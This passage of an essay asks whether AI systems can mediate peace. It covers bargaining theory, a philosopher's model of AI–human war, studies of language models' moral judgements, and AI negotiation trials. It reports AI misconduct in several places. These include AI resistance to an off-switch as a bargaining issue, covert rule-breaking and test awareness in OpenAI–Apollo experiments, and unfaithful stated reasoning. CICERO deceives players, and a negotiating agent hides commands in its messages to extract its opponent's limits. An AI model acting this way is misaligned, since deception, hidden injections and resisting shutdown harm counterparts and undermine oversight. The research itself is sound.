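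But a state can also bind itself in other ways. Fearon notes that a rising power may give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. *freeing thucydides*, a self-described speculative forum post, imagines rival powers handing their weapons to an AI system that would enforce an agreement indefinitely. The post acknowledges that examining the system's internal parameters wouldn't be enough to show how it would behave. If people could overcome that difficulty, the system would provide what B wants from A's conscience, whether or not it had a conscience itself. The post also warns that the agreement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it, and that leaders with bad aims could make those aims permanent.

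### War between AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain with us. Humans and AI systems of similar power would usually both gain from a deal, but Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance that they would fail to reach one.

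Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and nobody has ever fought such a war, in which germs, for example, could kill soldiers but not affect software. Goldstein recognises that this shows only that the outcome would be hard to predict, and that both sides might share the same uncertainty. He therefore adds reasons they might disagree: they may analyse evidence differently, each may bluff, and many people may assume that machines will always be docile and put humanity's chance of winning at 1. In the original example, if side A was certain it would win, it would demand at least 90, and B would agree only if it thought A's chance was at least 0.75.

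He also expects commitment problems, because AI systems keep improving as they get more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may increasingly help to build their successors. Humanity would be like B, facing a rival that will be stronger next year. Some of the obvious bargains would make this worse because they would shift power themselves. The machines would lose power if they accepted an off-switch, and people would lose it if they allowed the machines to improve themselves.

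Goldstein says there is no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it shifts power somewhat. This seems too strong, since he cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents may still be able to prevent war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. A right to improve slowly, under inspection, might be such a compromise. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and whether developers can avoid them is partly a technical question.

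A war between humans and an AI system could also be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI system may have no cities or civilians for us to spare in return, and its data centres may stand in the middle of our own cities. Such a war could become total even if neither side were wicked. But a machine that spared civilians because it is wrong to kill them wouldn't need anything in return, so moral motives matter more when the parties are too different to hold each other to a bargain.

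Most of Goldstein's remedies are meant to make a bargain possible without moral motives. He proposes better measurement of what AI systems can do and a cap on how fast they improve. He also suggests giving them a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. He wants more trade between AI systems and people, and to allow this, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations already do. This resembles Kant's hope that commerce would keep states from fighting. Trade would keep the peace only with systems that want something people can sell them, and only while buying it is easier for them than taking it.

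### Moral anger

The philosopher Hans-Georg Moeller argues in *Morality doesn't stop war and violence, it causes them* (2026) that moral conviction makes peace harder to reach. In his view, most people will kill on a large scale only if they believe they are fighting evil. Once they believe this, they want to see the enemy defeated or humiliated, and compromise looks like betrayal. A mediator has to let each side keep its self-esteem while reducing its contempt for the other. Moeller thinks this requires suspending morality and finding common ground in an "amoral grey area".

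The bargaining model shows how this could happen. In the original example, A would settle for 50. Suppose A's people now regard signing anything with murderers as a loss of 30. A then needs 80 to sign, but B will go no higher than 75, so no deal is possible even though neither side has misjudged the armies.

Moeller gives examples but doesn't compare more and less moralised wars, and some of his examples have other explanations. His first is the First World War. Fearon points out that German leaders were willing to risk that war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power, which they could have feared without thinking the Russians evil. Hidalgo (2025), in *The Shortcomings of Just War Theories and the Legitimacy of Just Peace*, argues that talk of just war tends to embellish military action and hide the political interests behind it. When it does, those interests may be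 what prolongs the war. Hidalgo wants people to be less certain that any war is just and to judge what they do by an ideal of just peace, rather than to give up morality.

Moeller's conclusion also depends on what he means by morality. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he treats it as a kind of communication that separates people who deserve esteem from people who don't. Someone can stop communicating this way and still act for moral reasons. The mediator who remembers the last winter of shelling may refuse to call either side evil precisely because she wants the shelling to stop. Moeller quotes a newspaper-style appeal from the start of the war in Ukraine that gives a moral reason for setting blame aside, which is that painful concessions are far better than endless fighting.

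His argument still favours a machine mediator. A mediator that felt no contempt for either army would have less judgement to suspend, provided it hadn't learned to condemn from its training text. It would be less useful to a party that had surrendered its own judgement entirely, because some demands deserve moral anger. If one side offers peace in exchange for the right to expel a minority, for example, both governments may prefer that deal to war.

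### What a bargain leaves out

So far these arguments concern negative peace, the absence of war. Reconciliation seems to need more than a deal that suits both sides. A commander who apologises for shelling a village has to mean it, and so does a widow who forgives him. If she says the words only to collect a pension, she hasn't forgiven him.

An apology depends on the offender's motives, while forgiveness depends on the victim's. The Salam Institute defines forgiveness as a voluntary change in the victim's feelings and attitude, which doesn't require the offender to show remorse or even be present. The widow can forgive a gunner who has never apologized and still want a court to try him. A government can grant an amnesty on her behalf in exchange for a ceasefire, but it can't offer her forgiveness as part of the deal.

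People also respond to signs of sincerity, since they can't observe it directly. The institute reports that the tone and wording of AI-generated apologies, and even emojis, can affect how willing people are to forgive. A well-written but insincere apology might therefore lead to real forgiveness. If the widow found out that the apology was insincere, she would probably feel wronged a second time, and the peace between the two villages would be weaker than it had looked. An insincere commander is in this respect less reliable than a sincere one, apart from whether he deserves any credit.

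### South Africa

Hattotuwa calls peace irreducibly human and gives Nelson Mandela as an example of what no AI system can replicate. The end of apartheid is therefore a hard test of explaining peace by self-interest, but self-interest explains a good deal of it. By the late 1980s the white government faced sanctions and continuing unrest, and the African National Congress (ANC) had little prospect of defeating the army. Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with Mandela, wrote in 1992 that their side was not dealing with a defeated enemy.

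The two sides also had a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. White South Africans were about to lose power permanently in a majority vote, and the ANC might not keep the promises it made before the election. Slovo proposed a "sunset clause" that would guarantee some years of shared government, along with protection for existing civil servants. The interim constitution of 1993 provided for a coalition government. It also set out principles that the final constitution had to respect and gave a new court the power to enforce them. In 1996 the court sent back the first draft of the final constitution. Purely self-interested negotiators, like Kant's devils, could have designed most of these arrangements.

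People without moral motives could also have designed South Africa's amnesty. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired, could grant amnesty to people who had committed crimes for political ends if they disclosed all the relevant facts. The law did not require them to be sorry. The amnesty gave a torturer a selfish reason to tell the truth, because silence left him open to prosecution. Just over seven thousand people applied, and the commission refused most of them.

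Mandela's conduct is harder to classify. When a white extremist murdered the popular ANC leader Chris Hani in April 1993, Mandela appealed for calm on television and pointed out that a white woman had helped the police catch the killer. He may have acted from conscience, but his party was also about to win an election, so he had good reason to make sure it took place. The broadcast alone doesn't show which motive he had. His record is better evidence. In 1985 he refused an offer of release from prison because he would have had to renounce violence first. Since he had stayed in prison rather than make a promise he didn't mean, his later promises were easier to believe. His character may therefore have let his enemies distinguish a sincere offer from a bluff, which Fearon thinks only costly signals can do.

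Self-interest explains very little about how some of the victims acted. In 1993 a crowd in a township near Cape Town killed Amy Biehl, an American student. Her parents did not oppose amnesty for the four men convicted of her murder, and two of the men later worked for the foundation the parents had set up in her name. No treaty required this of the Biehls, and they had no territory to gain. Their forgiveness also came too late to explain the settlement, since the election took place in April 1994, two years before the commission held its first hearings. Forgiveness may have made South Africa a better place to live afterwards, but one case can't show how much, and great inequality between black and white South Africans remained.

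Other families refused. The widow of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody in 1977, joined a challenge to the amnesty law in the Constitutional Court. She lost in 1996, and the settlement held without her consent.

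## What tests of language models show about moral understanding

Mandela's broadcast could not show whether he acted from conscience. Moral understanding, as Hills defines it, should be easier to test than a motive, because most of the items on her list are abilities. Psychologists and computer scientists have put many moral questions to language models, and readers often prefer the models' answers to human ones. But many models give a different answer when somebody rewords the question, and a model that reasons well in a test may behave differently outside it.

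### Answers that people prefer

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on ten short descriptions of someone breaking a rule. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were only breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer to each question. They asked GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first replies. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

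On the whole, participants preferred GPT-4's answers. They judged the author of those answers to be more intelligent, fairer, more trustworthy and a better person, though no more compassionate. The preference was consistent but not large. On a scale from −10 (chose the computer in all ten pairs) to +10 (always chose the student), the median score for overall quality was −1.4. Only seven people guessed that the author of some answers wasn't human. Once told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified that answer about 71 per cent of the time, and most mentioned its choice of words and its length. GPT-4 therefore failed the original Moral Turing Test but passed the comparative one, which requires only that a machine seem no less moral than a person.

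*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on fifty dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

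These ratings are weak evidence that the models understand ethics as well as an undergraduate, or as well as Appiah. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the man's right to safety and personal autonomy, and added that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. Both gave a good reason, and no rater doubted that armed robbery is wrong, so the raters were mostly comparing two ways of saying so. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the raters preferred GPT-4's answers for their style.

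People's approval is also a flawed measure of moral understanding. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot has had a lot of practice at producing answers that people rate highly. It may understand the moral questions it advises on, but people's liking its advice is weak evidence of that, because this training could produce well-liked advice even without understanding.

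The ratings are still some evidence of understanding. Hills's list includes the ability to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong, and a model that could only produce gibberish about the robbery would lack that ability. GPT-4 didn't produce gibberish, but its training text must have contained many explanations of why robbery is wrong, and it may have been reciting them, as Eleanor could recite her friend's explanation. To tell reciting from understanding, a tester has to change the case.

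### The same decision in different words

In an experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, language models tended to say no both to a moral question and to the same question worded the opposite way. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* explains this with the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether they leave the call to help, and the other asks whether they stay on the call rather than help. Anyone who says no to the first should say yes to the second, because both ask for the same decision.

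The experiment was one of four in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The three psychologists tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In this experiment, they gave the models and 491 people everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They measured how much more often respondents chose an option when the question was worded so that choosing it meant answering "no" rather than "yes". The average gap was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

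If respondents were otherwise evenly split about helping the roommate, the human gap would mean that about 48 in a hundred would help when helping takes a "yes", and about 52 when it takes a "no". With the largest gap among the models, the figures would be about 33 and 67, so the roommate would be twice as likely to get help when the question was about staying on the call rather than leaving it. These gaps are averages over many dilemmas, so people may have been more or less consistent about any one of them. The gaps also measure only a steady preference for "yes" or "no", so people who contradicted themselves equally often in both directions would show no gap.

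The models also had a second bias, which is easier to defend: they preferred whichever option meant doing nothing. In a version of the story where the call hasn't started and you are already sitting beside your roommate, you can help her by staying where you are. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction can be principled when the question is whether to kill one person to save five. It is harder to find a principle that makes a roommate's troubles matter more when you are already beside her.

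Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the psychologists compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its makers had tuned to be a good chatbot showed both biases. The raw version and one that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. The tendency to say no seems to come from a stage of training that a company could change, so these results can be explained without a missing conscience.

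It isn't confined to ethics either. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to share survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever is put to them. Instead the models leaned towards "no" in several languages, even where "no" meant agreement. Models also changed their moral choices when Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about those choices did not stand. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), an audit of sixteen models that compared "should" with "should not" in fourteen ethical scenarios, warns that a model may handle paraphrase well and still get negation wrong, turning a prohibition into its opposite.

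### Retesting newer models

All the models Cheung and colleagues tested are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using twenty dilemmas, nearly all copied word for word from the earlier study's materials. Huang tested some models at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations.

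For the basic comparison, Huang gave the model a story and a yes-or-no question that varied by one word: "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" If the model answers "no" to both, there are at least three possible reasons: a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward the option in a certain position, or a bias toward rejecting whatever somebody proposes. Huang separated these by also swapping the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

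Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had the largest bias, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 would mean that the form of the question decided every answer. Most of that bias came from favoring the word "no", and the rest came from favoring the second option. This figure is less reliable because the model often ignored the required format, so Huang could score fewer than half of the planned sets of answers. When the same model reasoned before answering, the bias shrank by 0.70. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, still had several biases with its reasoning off, but all of them were small at its maximum reasoning setting. All 23 configurations showed at least one measurable bias, and 20 still did under a stricter statistical standard.

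Huang found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when "approve" changed to "oppose", yet the neutral labels revealed a preference for giving the affirmative verdict, whatever it was. Its strength was 0.42, the largest in the study, but this result depended on how the question was reworded. When Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping one verb, the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, small enough to be chance.

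The biases were stronger in some dilemmas than in others. To gauge a model's views without a yes-or-no question, Huang had it rate each course of action on numerical scales, and these ratings stayed fairly stable across scales and phrasings. The wording of the yes-or-no question hardly mattered when the ratings clearly favoured one course, but it could decide the answer when they were nearly tied. That makes the inconsistency less alarming, since people torn between two options are also easily swayed, but it doesn't excuse it. Someone who can't decide whether to approve of a plan should be just as unsure whether to oppose it, but Sonnet 4.5 kept answering no to both questions.

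Most of the problem disappeared when Huang let the models answer in their own words. They chose one course of action in 97.5 per cent of more than 23,000 free-text answers. Two other models read the answers separately and agreed 99.3 per cent of the time on which course, if any, each answer had chosen. Those choices closely matched the numerical ratings. Much of the yes–no bias therefore comes from how researchers ask the question. An aide who wants a model's opinion of a ceasefire clause would do better to ask for a paragraph than for a yes or no.

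These results bear on one item in Hills's list, drawing a conclusion from the reasons for it. If a model's conclusion flips while the reasons stay the same, the reasons didn't settle the conclusion that time. By this measure the older models did poorly, and the best recent ones do well when they reason first. But a stable answer isn't necessarily a good one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured sacrificing someone in a dilemma set in Rwanda, while the other models on average strongly opposed it. Gemini's ratings were stable, its explanations weighed the consequences as a utilitarian would, and it was at least as consistent as the models that disagreed with it, though it may be wrong about the dilemma.

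### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes a way to evaluate more than how often a model gives good answers. It distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models both recommend that the wounded cross the river first, one because some of the wounded will die waiting and the other because "the wounded" and "first" often occur together in its training text. They perform equally well in this case, but their recommendations would differ if the wounded had only sprained ankles and a woman in the queue were about to give birth.

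Their definition is close to Hills's but does not require the ability to explain. It is stricter than defining competence as judging and acting well in a wide range of situations, because whether a model meets it also depends on what its good judgements are based on. They argue, on practical grounds, that competence is the better guide to what a model will do next. UAB, where the philosopher and co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. A hospital could not check every combination of patients in advance, so it would want to know what the model's past decisions had depended on.

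Haas and colleagues see several obstacles to testing moral reasoning in language models. A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. A moral decision usually depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and which ones matter varies with the context. People in different societies also disagree about what is appropriate, so a model that serves all of them can't simply be graded against one set of answers. Haas and colleagues recommend using both adversarial tests, which check whether a model relies on the wrong features, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence that it relies on the right ones. For the ferry queue, an adversarial test might describe the wounded as enemy soldiers and check whether the model moves them back. A confirmatory test might make one man's injury gradually worse and check whether the model moves him up.

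It is hard to measure even how well a language model performs on moral questions, let alone whether it understands them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison between two OpenAI models and 940 people who judged sixty situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the sixty situations, because the models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. Two sets of ratings can correlate highly without matching, as long as they rise and fall together.

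Some newer tests score reasoning as well as verdicts. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a thousand moral scenarios and had experts list what good reasoning about each should include or avoid, such as noticing who is at risk or weighing one duty against another. A model earns marks for the points it covers. In a smaller set of 150 examples, they tested whether models could reason within five ethical theories, and found a bias towards some of them, notably Kant's ethics and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The version published in 2026 reports that scores in mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well a model reasoned about morality. This counts against the expectation that moral understanding will arrive automatically as models become more capable.

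However, a model can score well on a checklist by mentioning everything relevant, even if nothing it mentions affects its verdict, and language models usually mention a lot. The scenarios may also make the task easier. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that most tests use neat stories with the moral features already in plain view. When a brief states that forty wounded people will die if the convoy waits, the reader doesn't have to work out which facts matter, which is the hardest part. The mediator is more likely to get a hundred pages about fuel and road repairs, with a line in an annex saying that the field hospital has run out of blood.

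Kilov and colleagues tested six language models, untrained people and professional philosophers on both kinds of story. In the first version of their paper, the models generally did better than untrained people on standard stories, but several did significantly worse than people on new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones handle long documents better, so the size of the gap has probably changed. The reversal still shows that a high score on standard stories can depend on the stories leaving out irrelevant details. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, three of the same researchers, make the general point in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not assess the moral reasoning that real use requires.

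### Which of Hills's abilities the tests reach

Hills's list gives a way to see how much of moral understanding these studies have actually examined.

| Ability | Closest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | None of these studies tests it directly | Whether a model that accepts an explanation can use it afterwards |
| Explain why in one's own words | Raters liked the explanations in the study by Aharoni and colleagues | Whether the model worked them out or reproduced familiar ones |
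| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Huang found stable answers in clear cases and unstable ones near a tie | Whether the reason produced the conclusion |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Kilov and colleagues found some models weak when irrelevant details hid the facts that mattered | How current models do on cases that are really new |
| Give the right reason for a conclusion | Chiu and colleagues scored reasons against experts' lists | Whether the model would have reached the same verdict without that reason |
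| Give the right reason in a similar case | Only indirect evidence | Whether the stated reason changes when the relevant fact changes |

The first and last abilities are the least tested, though neither would be very hard to test. For the first, a researcher could explain to a model why the wounded should cross before the officers, and then ask about a shipment of insulin without repeating the explanation. This would come close to testing whether Eleanor has learned something from her friend or only remembers it. For the last, the researcher needs pairs of stories that differ in one fact. In one story the prisoners are ill, and in the other they are well but the guards have been beating them. The prisoners should go home early in both. A model that grasps the reason would mention illness in the first case and beatings in the second, whereas a model with a stock answer would talk about human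 dignity in both.

Most of the remaining doubts concern whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produce its verdicts, and there is evidence that sometimes they aren't. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. People do this too. A manager who dislikes an applicant's accent will find something to object to in the applicant's record, and may believe the objection. But it isn't the manager's real reason, and a model's paragraph about human dignity could likewise have little to do with its answer.

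Researchers can sometimes check by examining a model's internal representations. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues found a single direction in the internal space of BERT, an early language model, that roughly separated phrases for things people consider right from phrases for things they consider wrong. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues located directions for concepts such as honesty and morality in larger models, then altered the models' internal activity along them. This changed what the models did, including how often they behaved immorally in text-based games. The second result is more important because it shows that the internal representations affect the models' behavior.

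That is the kind of evidence needed under a functional account of competence, and Block's machine could never supply it. But a representation of what people consider wrong still falls well short of Hills's kind of understanding. BERT could not hold a conversation, let alone say why cruelty is wrong, yet it had something like a moral direction. An engineer might find a similar direction for rudeness or for French. It would help to show that when a model recommends sending the wounded first, its representation of their danger causes the recommendation, and that the same representation plays this role in the insulin case.

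### Conduct outside the test

Even a model that passed every test on the list might not behave as its answers suggest, and the mismatch is sometimes visible within a single session. Harvard's Ash Center describes *Crocodile Tears*, a study of four leading models by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu. Faced with hard ethical trade-offs, the models reported feeling conflicted and then made sweeping choices as if nothing had been in doubt. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than the title implies, since a judge may also feel torn over a case and still have to pass a definite sentence. It would be a worse sign if a model claimed to be torn in case after case and chose the same side every time, because users could then learn nothing from those claims.

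Companies also change models after testers have finished with them. Huang noticed that between two rounds of testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing, under the same name, to discuss a pair of dilemmas about a vet. Turning on one reasoning setting made it answer them again. Users of a hosted model may discover such a change only by asking the same question twice, whereas a mediator whose views on euthanasia changed overnight would at least know that they had changed and could be asked about it.

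The more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published experiments on what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an assessment. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions less likely. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

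Kant's merchant presents the same problem, because his regular customers see only his honest side. When testing people, researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by watching someone who thinks he is alone. With a language model, they have to build a situation realistic enough to pass as genuine, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing will be harder to deceive than most people. Better moral reasoning might even make the problem worse, since whatever helps a model identify what a situation requires may also help it detect that the situation is staged.

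Tests are still useful, because a bad result is harder to explain away than a good one. Suppose a company's pre-release tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority. A model that suspects it is being tested has some reason to hide a tendency to exceed its authority and little reason to fake one. A defender of the model could say that it may have taken the tests for a game with nothing at stake, as someone might rob a bank in a video game, but it would be reckless to release the model to find out.

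The same model might explain fluently why an assistant shouldn't exceed its instructions, and exceed them anyway. It would then have at least part of the moral understanding Hills describes but fail to act on it, much like the selfish nutritionist. A delegation that wanted a model to monitor the ceasefire line would learn more from how often the model had exceeded its instructions than from what it wrote about the wounded.

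## What happened when AI systems negotiated and mediated

People who deny that machines can negotiate usually say that a machine can't understand the other side, earn its trust or make a promise. Since 2022 researchers have had AI systems bargain over territory and rent, draft statements for divided groups, and advise imaginary governments in nuclear crises. Negotiating draws on several capacities: understanding what the parties want, proposing terms, persuading people to accept them, earning trust, and being bound by a promise. Each trial tested only some of these, so a machine could do very well in one and still be of little use to two armies at war.

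### Bargaining in games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private before every turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players rarely gain much without allies, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. In November 2022 Meta published results for CICERO, a program that played the game online and negotiated with people by typed message. One part of CICERO predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 games against 82 people, CICERO averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine.

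Meta's researchers had tried to make CICERO honest by having its language model base each message on the moves CICERO was planning for that turn, and Meta called the result largely honest and helpful. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would come to England's defence if anyone entered it. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany they could attack. In another game CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

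The second message is stranger, because CICERO had nothing to gain by it. The language model produced something plausible but false that a person in that chat might have typed. The betrayal of England is less surprising, since Diplomacy players often betray each other and the game rewards them for it. But Meta's researchers acknowledged that CICERO evaluated its messages only in relation to the current turn, not for how they might affect a relationship later in the game. A promise could therefore match CICERO's plan when it was sent and have no bearing on its plan for the next turn.

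In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people. CICERO consistently outplayed them, but the researchers attributed its wins to tactics and concluded that it was still limited at persuasion and deception. The wins therefore show that CICERO was good at proposing moves that suited an ally. They are much weaker evidence that it could persuade people, and almost no evidence that it deserved their trust.

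The largest trial of bargaining between machines was a competition organised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and every negotiator was matched against every other. In about 120,000 negotiations, they bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The researchers rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

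Warm agents reached more deals but earned less per deal. If a warm agent closes eight deals in ten at 40 points each and a cold one closes six at 50, the warm agent finishes with 320 points and the cold one with 300. In the competition, warm agents came out ahead in the negotiations over leases and jobs, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but they reached deals no more often and left less for the two sides to share.

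The agent that claimed the most for itself used a trick that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it would accept, then complained about any offer worse than that. The other agents rated it in the bottom 4 per cent for how pleasant it was to deal with. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and protected its notes from such tricks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, and its opponents were satisfied.

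These results challenge the idea that warmth is useless between machines because they have no feelings to soothe. They are weaker evidence about trust. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which had learned from text in which people respond well to courtesy. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, and nobody had to deliver the chair, so an agent that would have kept its word had no way to show it. Vaccaro and colleagues tested proposals and a little persuasion, and left to later work whether warmth still helps when the parties meet again and remember each other.

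### Drafting statements for divided groups

The best-known attempt to hand a mediator's work to a machine is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach fair agreements by reasoning together under the right conditions. It works with small groups in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

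1. Each member writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. The members read the selected draft and write criticisms, and the machine uses these to produce a revised statement in the same way.

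The third step does most of what a mediator does when she judges whether the colonel will accept a sentence. The machine only has to predict well which sentence he would prefer, and it can do this without knowing what it is like to be him.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers had some participants mediate by writing statements for their groups. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and rated its statements clearer, more informative and less biased. After the discussions, members' views on the questions had moved closer together. The statements that did best followed the majority but took account of the minority's objections. The project involved 5,734 people, including a virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population.

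A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants. An experienced mediator might have done better than both. Writing is also only part of a mediator's job, which includes deciding whom to telephone first, noticing that a delegate has stopped talking, and persuading someone who has left the room to come back. The Habermas Machine did none of this, and its participants risked nothing by signing a statement about the voting age. The trial tested how well the machine could propose statements and comprehend what people had been willing to write down.

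Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace to use similar methods with more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including some from Gaza. Participants answered questions and voted on one another's answers. Language models helped turn the answers into joint statements, and the researchers favoured those with support on both sides. The final statements included demands to world leaders, and at least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each one.

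That is a remarkable result for the months after October 2023, but the participants already worked for peace. The governments and armed groups doing the fighting took no part, and the statements committed no one to stop. The project shows that a machine can help find wording that people on both sides of a real conflict accept, but it does not show whether their leaders would accept it.

Konya had co-founded Remesh, a company whose platform lets a moderator put an open question to hundreds of people at once. They reply in their own words and vote on a sample of other people's replies, and the software estimates how many of the group would agree with each reply. In 2020, when the pandemic made large meetings difficult, the UN mission in Libya used the platform to learn what people wanted from the talks.

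Remesh sorted opinions, UN officials decided what to do with them, and Libyan delegates negotiated, so this was consultation rather than mediation. Remesh helped with comprehending only the views of people who had a phone and were willing to use it to discuss politics. Military delegations from the two sides signed a ceasefire that October, but nobody can say how much the consultations contributed to the political talks that followed, and the elections planned for December 2021 never took place.

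### Advising governments in a crisis

The simulator of Ukraine peace agreements that Jordan discusses comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its designers gave it hundreds of past peace treaties and news reports about each side's position, and it looks for terms that both might accept. But governments often hide how far they would go, as Fearon points out, so a program based on their public statements has data only on what they say they want. Its acceptance scores are predictions that people can check only against what Russia and Ukraine eventually sign or refuse. Until then, the simulator tests only whether AI can propose terms, and it may be most useful for suggesting combinations that tired officials have overlooked.

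In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS also tested how language models advise on nuclear weapons. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. They recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

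The same model often gave different advice on the same crisis. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer but not all. A foreign minister would soon stop consulting an adviser who changed their mind about a nuclear threat when nothing else had changed. The models also chose a nuclear option more often for North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than for the United States (10 per cent), although some of this gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

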